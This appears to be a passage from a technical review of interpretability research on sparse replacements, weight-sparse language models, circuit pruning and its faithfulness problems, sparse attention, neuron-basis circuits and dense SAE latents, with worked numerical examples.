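One commenter on the work of Lange and colleagues wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's output was wrong. The commenter suggested running the network on values other than 1 and −1 and checking whether the ordinary transcoder did better there. The commenter saw faithfulness as a matter of predicting behaviour on new kinds of input.

For example, this test could find a hand-built shortcut made of four latents of the form $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$, one for each choice of signs. The shortcut gives the correct value of i on all 16 original inputs. But when a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, e is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1 in the original network. All four shortcut latents are 0 on this input, so the shortcut gives 0.

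The reply was that the test would be worthwhile, but that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, including new ones, but an explanation of how one works would be false for the other. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

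The disagreement is smaller than it looks if the tests include changes inside the model. Deleting a partial sum halfway through would affect the two ways of multiplying differently, even though they give the same output for every input. The right steps therefore matter to researchers who use circuits to plan such interventions, and to anyone who wants to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it. The commenter's standard is enough for someone who only needs to predict outputs, but a low error on ordinary text doesn't meet it.

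Another commenter argued that a faithful one-step CLT should be possible because a single MLP layer could compute the whole Boolean function. A single layer could, but this network uses two steps, so a one-step CLT would not be faithful to it.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Sparse replacements can also be checked against a known circuit in a real model, such as the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which handles prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In the original study of this circuit, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and that the boundary moves with the starting year. Dunefsky and colleagues later tried transcoders on the circuit. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824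 latents on the same model. It built an attribution graph for the prompt above, picked out the latents that most affected the ten most likely answers, and ran them on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

The CLT yielded relevant latents without any of the experiments the original study needed. One latent in layer 8 responds to later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals, but it mostly promotes end years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. A third contributes only when the starting year is 11. The graph also contains a latent unrelated to the task. It promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fires before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

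Goodfire remarks that the narrowest latents look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons of the original study do. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from how sparsity shapes transcoders. They point to addition as a similar case, where other work found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, while attribution graphs show separate latents for particular combinations of digits. They write that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures.

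The comparison has weaknesses. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt with the starting year 11, so one would expect to find latents specialised in numbers near 11. It also measured each latent's effect on the output in isolation, and for several latents that effect did not match the text that activated them most.

The graph for one starting year is small whether the model compares two numbers or looks up the answer. Across all the starting years, a comparison would reuse the same few latents, while a lookup table would need new ones for each range of years. Telling the two apart requires counting the latents and edges for the whole task, which Goodfire did not do.

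## Making the model itself sparse (November 2025 to 2026)

A transcoder is a separate network with its own weights, so it can reach a model's output by different steps. Reading circuits directly from the model avoids that risk, but an ordinary model has far too many connections to read. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Each neuron in such a model can depend on only a few others, whatever the input.

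### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100 percent and falls, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also keep only the largest 1 in 4 activations at most nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

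A dense model can spread one concept over hundreds of channels, where a channel is one coordinate of a vector such as the residual stream. When only a few weights can be nonzero, spreading a concept uses up connections needed elsewhere, so training should favour storing each concept in a few channels.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. Every node $i$ gets a trainable score $\tau_i$, and its activation $x_i$ becomes

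$$\tilde{x}_i = H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1 - H(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation on the training text. A node with a negative score therefore stays at its average and carries no information about the prompt. The search minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes it keeps. The researchers then compare the circuits that reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

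The same scores apply to every prompt and token position. The edges of the resulting circuit are the non-zero weights between the kept nodes. These edges stay the same across the task, unlike those of an attribution graph, which are specific to one prompt.

Circuits from a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. When the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes, the model's performance on the task collapsed. Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

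Making the weights sparser also made the activations sparser. The training does not force the residual stream to be sparse, but its kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. In SAEs and transcoders, by contrast, sparse activations did not lead to sparse connections. Forcing the activations to be sparse as well improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction up to a point, then made it worse.

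### Two circuits in full

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, two MLP neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The first neuron determines where an attention head in a later layer attends, and the head copies the value of the second. Suppose the string opens with a single mark, where the two neurons have values 1 and −1, and both are 0 on every token inside the string. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies −1, and the model predicts a single mark.

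The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could find such a circuit from the weights alone. Their account simplifies by assuming that the head looks for a quotation mark in the same way at every position. To test this, they fixed the signal the head uses for that search at a constant value, which raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the signal.

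The second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A channel in an early attention head is active on every opening bracket. The head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes the channel's average over those tokens to the residual stream, and this average indicates nesting depth. A head in a later layer turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. By default, this head attends to a fixed target called an attention sink, and it attends elsewhere only when the depth signal is strong enough to outweigh the sink.

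Averaging is a poor way to count, and the researchers used the circuit to predict how it would fail. The table shows what the circuit would do with four inputs if each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
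| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers are made up, but both failures occurred in the real model. Long nested lists made the full, unpruned model predict one closing bracket instead of two, and a misleading comment made it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which is some evidence that they average too, although different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

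These predictions are the paper's best evidence that a circuit describes what the model does, and stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because the researchers derived them from the circuit and then tested them on the whole model.

The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the first. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons that the simplified account omits have 1,217 more. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts made for the task. They only partly explain a third circuit, in which one attention head copies a variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place again and copy the type. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had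 picked them because they looked simple.

Some nodes still have several meanings, particularly in the circuits for harder tasks. Others carry information in how strongly they are active, as the depth signal does, so a label such as "active inside a list" does not fully explain them.

### Cost and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered non-zero weights break up the blocks. On one common data-centre chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than everything else. Better software could close some of the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, and that nobody will train the most capable models this way.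 They also could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, both problems remain.

A sparse model can also be used to explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges. Before each attention and MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid models, which start in one network and cross to the other at a single point. Training on every mixture of the two networks' layers would be ideal, but there are too many. Bridge training is stricter than training a transcoder, because the two networks have to agree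 at every layer in a form that the rest of either network can use.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change for the dense model. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's quotation channel to the value it has for a single mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results show that the dense model uses the information these channels represent, but not that it computes this information by the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call the work on bridges preliminary.

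### Circuits the model does not use

The circuit-size comparison depends on the pruning procedure. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori tested whether that procedure finds circuits the model really uses. He trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer transformers on simple children's stories and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. These results mostly confirm the original finding.

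He then pruned a sparse model on a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was "when", and after the same opening with a male name it was "is". No model would have learned this rule from the stories, but a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it with over 95 percent accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but a small circuit with a low loss is not by itself evidence that the model contains the mechanism.

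Comparing nodes before and after pruning showed the same problem in circuits for real tasks. In the full model, the attention head that handles pronouns attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it kept only channels that are nearly inactive on words other than names, so averaging over the sentence passes on just the name. An explanation based on the circuit would leave out the step in which the full model locates the name.

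Some nodes changed their role completely. One was active on female names in the pruned model and on male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

The clearest test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The prompts used for pruning always paired names of opposite genders, so two rules fit the data. One gives the pronoun the gender of the first name, and the other gives it the gender opposite to that of the second name. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender, as in "when rita was at the house, mia hugged her", where the second rule gives "him". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have been using something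 like the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences because they used the second rule, which the full model does not rely on.

### How pruning can cheat

Normalisation explains part of this. Before a transformer predicts a token, it rescales the final activation vector to a standard length. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has length 20. After rescaling, the answer has strength 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning removes nine of the ten nodes and most of the rest of the vector, so that its length falls to 2, the remaining node gives 1/2 = 0.5, the same effect as all ten. Drori prevented this by fixing the rescaling factors at their values from the full model, and the circuits became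 much larger at the same loss. But fixing the factors didn't reliably solve the problem, since on same-gender sentences it improved the circuits from one model and made those from another worse.

In a comment on Drori's post, Bushnaq described a more general way that pruning can produce false circuits, which his team had also seen when pruning graphs built from parameter decompositions. Pruning can select nodes whose removal itself creates the right answer. Suppose that after a female name one node adds 3 to the score for the word "when" and another subtracts 3. The two cancel, so the model never predicts "when". If pruning removes the second node, the first looks like a circuit for the nonsense task. A large network has so many possible combinations of removals that pruning may be able to produce almost any behaviour.

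Gao and colleagues had argued that their method was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because putting a network into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it. This would be a good argument if the removed nodes were chosen at random, but the search looks for removals that keep the task loss low, so it can find the rare ones that help. The nonsense task shows that it does find them, at least when removing a node means setting it to zero.

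Bushnaq proposes the remedy his team uses in parameter decomposition, an adversarial search for which of the other nodes to leave on to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the search would leave the second node on, and the supposed circuit would fail. The search has to remove the same nodes across a whole batch of text, which stops it from exploiting random noise on single inputs.

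Drori's method differed from that of the original work, which limits what his tests show about it. He set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits in nearly all of his comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. A commenter who had run their own experiments reported that averages can also give the smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. He also cautioned that his results show a flaw in the pruning and little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He proposed repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models with a procedure that finds faithful circuits. Until someone does, the figure of 16 times smaller describes the circuits this pruning procedure returns, and it may not describe the mechanisms in the models.

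### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested, without extracting any circuits, whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally sees. They removed one weight at a time, so the results could not come from searching for a combination of removals whose effects cancel out.

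For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify the places where the weight matters. One function, for example, checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". To score a function $f$, the researchers measured the model's loss in four conditions: $L_0$ with the weight intact, $L_\varnothing$ with it removed everywhere, $L_f$ with it present only where $f$ applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ with it present only where $f$ does not apply. The score is the smaller of

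$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. If restoring the weight only where $f$ applies lowers the loss to 3.001, and restoring it only where $f$ doesn't apply lowers the loss to 3.009, both numbers are 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens, because a function that applies everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

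The table shows the share of non-zero MLP weights that passed. The first model is from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models are from Drori's replication.

| Model | Same text used to write the function | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
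| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models grew as the test became stricter, which means that many of the apparent explanations in the dense models came from the particular text. The four models stayed in the same order with each of four language models as the writer, although the pass rates moved by up to about 30 percentage points. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the study, used the results for new text as its headline figures, which is why higher percentages also circulate.

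One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these weights identify single-digit numbers, and others identify two-digit or three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" correctly describes the neuron's activation but leaves out these differences between its weights. They would be very hard to see in a dense neuron with thousands of inputs.

The result is encouraging but modest. Even in the best model, 85 percent of non-zero weights failed the strict test, as did about three quarters of those with large effects. Some of the failures may come from the functions, which rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens and cannot express a state such as "inside an open string". Part of the gap may also come from noisier scores in the dense models, where few weights change the loss by much on their own. Knowing when a weight matters also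 does not show what it contributes to the computation.

### Pruning an ordinary model after training

Training a sparse model from the beginning takes a lot of computation, but pruning an existing dense model doesn't seem to have the same benefits, at least for image classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70 percent of the weights from a vision transformer, which handles patches of an image the way a language model handles tokens. A short period of further training then recovered most of the vision transformer's accuracy.

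The circuits for recognising single categories had about 2.5 times fewer edges than those in the dense model, but no fewer nodes. This reduction is smaller than expected from pruning alone, since keeping 30 percent of the weights between the same nodes would leave about 3.3 times fewer edges with no change in how the model works. Individual neurons did not respond more selectively to one category, latents from SAEs trained on the pruned model were no clearer, and maps of the image regions that mattered were no more accurate.

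The latest version of the study, from November 2026, addresses the problems Drori raised. It holds the normalisation factors fixed and compares circuits that match their full models equally well. On average, the dense model's circuits contain 15.0 percent of all nodes, and the pruned models' circuits contain 15.6 to 15.9 percent. Without the fixed factors, the pruned models' circuits can look smaller, which alone could have reversed the conclusion.

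Zhang also tested whether the model relies on the dense circuits. Removing weights without further training lowered the model's accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92 percent. Across 100 categories, restoring a category's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights from another category's circuit or from random nodes undid at most 42 percent.

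Zhang's explanation is that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around few connections, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has organised. This fits both sets of results, but the two studies also differ in data, architecture and sparsity (70 to 90 percent of weights are zero in one, up to 99.9 percent in the other). Training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start would distinguish these explanations.

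### Factoring a weight matrix into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also start from a trained dense model, but they add units instead of only deleting weights. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zero:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. A unit that reads 10 channels and writes to 10 accounts for 100 entries of $W$ with only 20 edges, so $W$ can be dense even when $A$ and $B$ are sparse.

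The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of the model's real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries. It alternates between improving $A$ with $B$ held fixed and improving $B$ with $A$ held fixed. In comparisons on single matrices, it matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent of the data used to train them. Another version needs only the weights and no data, but it uses some of its limited non-zero entries on input directions that the model rarely uses.

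Yan and colleagues compared circuits for familiar tasks, such as the greater-than task, only when the replacements' prediction losses differed by at most 0.001. In GPT-2 and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to reproduce the behaviour, and removing fewer edges was enough to destroy it. Exact factorisations with dense columns, used as a control, lacked this advantage, so it comes from the sparsity rather than from factoring itself. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once also worked, once they had trained the non-zero values further to stop small errors from building up.

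This takes far less compute than training a sparse model, and it stays close to the original weights. However, the edges lead to the original model's channels, each of which usually takes part in many features, so even a unit with only ten inputs may be hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues also measure circuits by replacing the units outside them with their average values. They rank units by estimated effect instead of searching over combinations, which makes them less likely to choose removals whose effects cancel out, but they do not test the circuits against an adversary that restores some of the removed units.

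### Sparse attention

Weight sparsity limits which channels can affect each other, but a model also has edges between tokens, which attention heads create when they move information from one position to another. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed most of these edges from trained models. In ordinary attention, every earlier token gets a positive share of the head's attention, however small. Their version adds a gate for each pair of tokens, which either lets information through or blocks it completely. If a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, only the first token contributes.

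Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target. It gives more weight to prediction when the loss is above the target, and more weight to closing gates when the loss is below it. An extra term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

| Model | Original loss | Loss with sparse attention | Open gates |
|---|---|---|---|
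| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

On a 64-token passage, GPT-2's heads keep fewer than ten links each on average. The loss is nearly unchanged, and the larger model does about as well as before on a range of benchmarks. So most of the connections between tokens in these models seem unnecessary.

The sparse models also had simpler circuits, which accounted for the same share of the behaviour with as few as a quarter of the attention heads and a hundredth of the edges between components. An edge in an attribution graph often passes through dozens of heads. In the sparse models, fewer heads carried each edge, so the researchers could identify which ones were responsible. This addresses a gap in attribution graphs, which take attention patterns as given without explaining them.

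However, the circuits describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. In a toy example from the same paper, a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers spreads information over all the tokens when it trains normally, but uses a few clear links when training penalises attention edges. Both get the sums right, but studying the second would not show how the first one adds. Draye and colleagues also weakened their comparison of circuit sizes by trying both zeros and averages as replacements for the removed components and reporting whichever gave the smaller circuits. This kind of selection misled Drori.

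### A transformer built for sparse activations

In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories. Its design is almost the opposite of the one Gao and colleagues used. Only about 1 in 1,000 of its MLP neurons is active on a token, but all its weights can be non-zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero, and up to 1 in 4 neurons can be active.

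Sparse activations made the neurons much easier to describe. The neurons averaged 0.866 on an automatic score of the kind that Heap and colleagues tested on random networks. Guessing gives 0.5. A dense model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and a dense model with equally many neurons scored 0.667, so the extra width does not explain the gain. Such scores are weak evidence about computation, but they are stronger evidence here than for SAE latents, because the neurons are the model's own units.

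The design is also less demanding than one might expect. Across 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with

$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the MLP about 2.3 times wider compensates for this. This holds for small models on simple stories, and no one has tested the formula at larger scale.

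They also extracted circuits for single predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", one to hunger, and the last few promote verbs for eating. Strongly lowering the hunger neuron's activation made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, fewer than 50 neurons were enough, and the median was 12.

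These circuits are small because few neurons are active on any one prompt. Each circuit applies to a single prompt, while those of Gao and colleagues have to work on a whole task with the same nodes and weights. Across different texts, a neuron can still depend on thousands of earlier ones, as an SAE latent can. The search zeroes every neuron outside the circuit and adds neurons until one probability is high enough, so it is open to the same cheating as Drori's pruning, and more so because it has to fit only one prediction. The intervention on the hunger neuron is better evidence because it tests a claim about the neuron's role that the search did not optimise for.

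## How sparse the computation of ordinary models is (2026)

Gao and colleagues forced their models to have few connections. Ordinary models have almost no zero weights, but anyone who looks for circuits in them assumes that their computation is sparse under some description. Several groups tested this assumption in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other, mostly because they counted different things.

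### How much of the graph one input needs

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of its connections a model needs to make its prediction for one text. They represented the model's computation as a graph with a node for each token's vector at each layer. An attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another, an MLP edge carries the output of an MLP layer at one token, and a residual edge passes a token's vector on unchanged.

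They rated each edge by the size of the vector it carries, measured as the sum of its absolute entries. Starting from the last vector of the final token, they worked backwards and kept every connected edge whose rating exceeded a threshold. They set all the other edges to zero and compared the reduced model's prediction $\hat{P}$ with the original prediction $P$, using the total variation distance:

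$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|P(v) - \hat{P}(v)\big|.$$

Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reduced model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is 0.2, even though both models give the first token the highest probability. Kervadec and colleagues measured this distance at 15 thresholds and plotted the error against the share of edges kept. Their estimate of density is the area under that curve. It is close to zero if a few edges are enough to reproduce the full model's output, and larger if the error persists until most edges are restored.

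One study tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. The error fell roughly linearly as edges were restored, with no sign that a small set of edges accounted for most of the drop. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, restoring 30 percent of the edges recovered the most likely token and little more. Density varied a lot between inputs, and inputs that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others (the average rank correlation was 0.48). Rarer words needed more edges. The team concluded that language models generally compute densely.

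A few months later the same group reported "pervasive sparsity" in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026). The new study used the same kind of graph but rated each edge by its share of the total size of all edges into the same node. Suppose an edge of size 2 enters a node whose incoming edges add up to 4, and an edge of size 10 enters a node whose incoming edges add up to 200. The new rule ranks the first edge higher, with a share of 0.5 against 0.05, whereas the old rule ranks the second higher. The new method also adds one edge at a time, always the highest-rated one it can reach, until it has used up a fixed budget.

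With this ranking, 0.1 percent of the edges recovered the most likely token in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 1 percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. Recovering the most likely token took about 300 times fewer edges than the first study needed in OLMo 2. The passages were twice as long, which might explain a factor of about four, because the number of possible attention edges grows with the square of the length. Most of the rest probably comes from the ranking. Such measurements give only an upper limit on how many edges a prediction needs, since a better method may find a smaller set. The straight line in the first study therefore depended on the search method as much as on the models.

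The small core is similar across texts. For two random texts, about half of the model parts that appeared in either core appeared in both. About 80 percent of the core's edges lie in the early and early-middle layers. Attention accounts for over 99 percent of all possible edges but only about half of those in the core. This fits the finding that further training can turn off nearly all attention links with little loss in performance.

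Neither study answers the question about latents. A 100-token text in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges, so a core of 0.1 percent still has about 5,000. Each edge also carries a whole vector, and a single MLP edge contains the computation of thousands of neurons, which is what a Jacobian SAE tries to make sparse. The measured sparsity shows that most routes between tokens and layers matter little for one prediction, but a latent could still depend on thousands of others along the routes that remain.

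### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether circuits within MLP layers need a learned dictionary. Marks and colleagues had found that neuron circuits for grammar needed far more nodes than latent circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong units. Earlier work used the entries of the MLP layer's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together, whereas they used the neurons before that step. The activation function acts separately on each neuron but not on each output coordinate, which makes single neurons the natural units. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

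They also replaced integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues had used, with relevance patching (RelP). RelP makes the model nearly linear for one input and then takes a single gradient. Like an attribution graph, it freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The activation function in this model is $x\,\sigma(x)$, and RelP holds the factor $\sigma(x)$ constant too. A neuron's score is then

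$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is", computed in the linearised model, and $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between "The parents" and "The parent".

The only remaining product is the one inside the gated MLP. Suppose both factors equal $x$ and $x = 2$. The output is 4 and the derivative is $2x = 4$, so the input times the derivative is 8, twice the output. RelP halves the gradient at every such product so that the scores add up correctly.

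Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested them on 40 new pairs in the unmodified model. With every other neuron set to its average, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of latents from SAEs on the MLP outputs were no smaller than the neuron circuits at the same quality.

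The sparsity in the paper's title refers to the small number of nodes, and the edges were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per example, and kept the strongest edges. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80 percent of the model's preference. That is an average of about 100 incoming edges per neuron if all 1,000 stayed in the graph. A reader could list the neurons in this circuit but would struggle to follow how they affect each other.

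They also traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

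This result weakens the case for learned dictionaries based on circuit size. Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and avoid the feature splitting and absorption that occur as a dictionary grows. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with neurons. *Circuit Tracing* made only a weaker comparison, selecting neurons by how active they were. A dictionary could still be worthwhile if its units were easier to name or had fewer edges between them, but the experiments compared neither. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to read easily.

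### A dense part that dictionaries encode badly

SAEs regularly learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that in Gemma 2 models these latents fire on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and come in pairs with opposite directions. They come in pairs because latents usually cannot be negative, so a variable that is sometimes 2 and sometimes −2 needs one latent for each sign, and neither is active more than about half the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that dense latents serve functions in the model and are not noise from training.

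Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, suggest that dense latents come largely from a part of the activations that has no good sparse description. They trained SAEs on the middle of Gemma 2 2B and added a second path next to each one. The path compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands it again:

$$\hat{x} = \underbrace{U V x}_{\text{dense, rank 24}} + \underbrace{W^{\text{dec}} s}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

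The number of dense latents fell by up to 84 percent, and the remaining latents scored better on tests of how well single latents match known concepts. Deng and colleagues call what the dense path absorbs a computational scaffold. Removing it raised the prediction loss 7.5-fold, compared with 2.9-fold for removing the 787 SAE latents most aligned with it. Removing the scaffold also reduced accuracy at identifying the topic of exam questions from 98.7 percent to chance, whereas removing 2,048 latents related to topic changed almost nothing. So a standard dictionary spreads this information over so many latents that a circuit made from a few of them would miss most of it.

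Removing the scaffold probably makes Gemma's predictions worse than uniform guesses. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 12.5. A 7.5-fold rise takes the loss above that if the model's normal loss is above 1.7, which is likely on ordinary text. The removal seems to push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from lost information. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which are nearly the same as the scaffold directions, raised the loss only 2.8-fold, so the size of the effect depends on small differences in what is removed.

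*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the trouble SAEs have here. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lies along one direction, because of a few extremely large activations. An SAE that limits only the number of active latents can rebuild that direction with one latent, or with several that partly point along it and cancel elsewhere. Every training run finds a different set. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal had the largest effect did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Much of their apparent importance came from the cancellation, because removing one latent leaves the others unbalanced, which damages the predictions.

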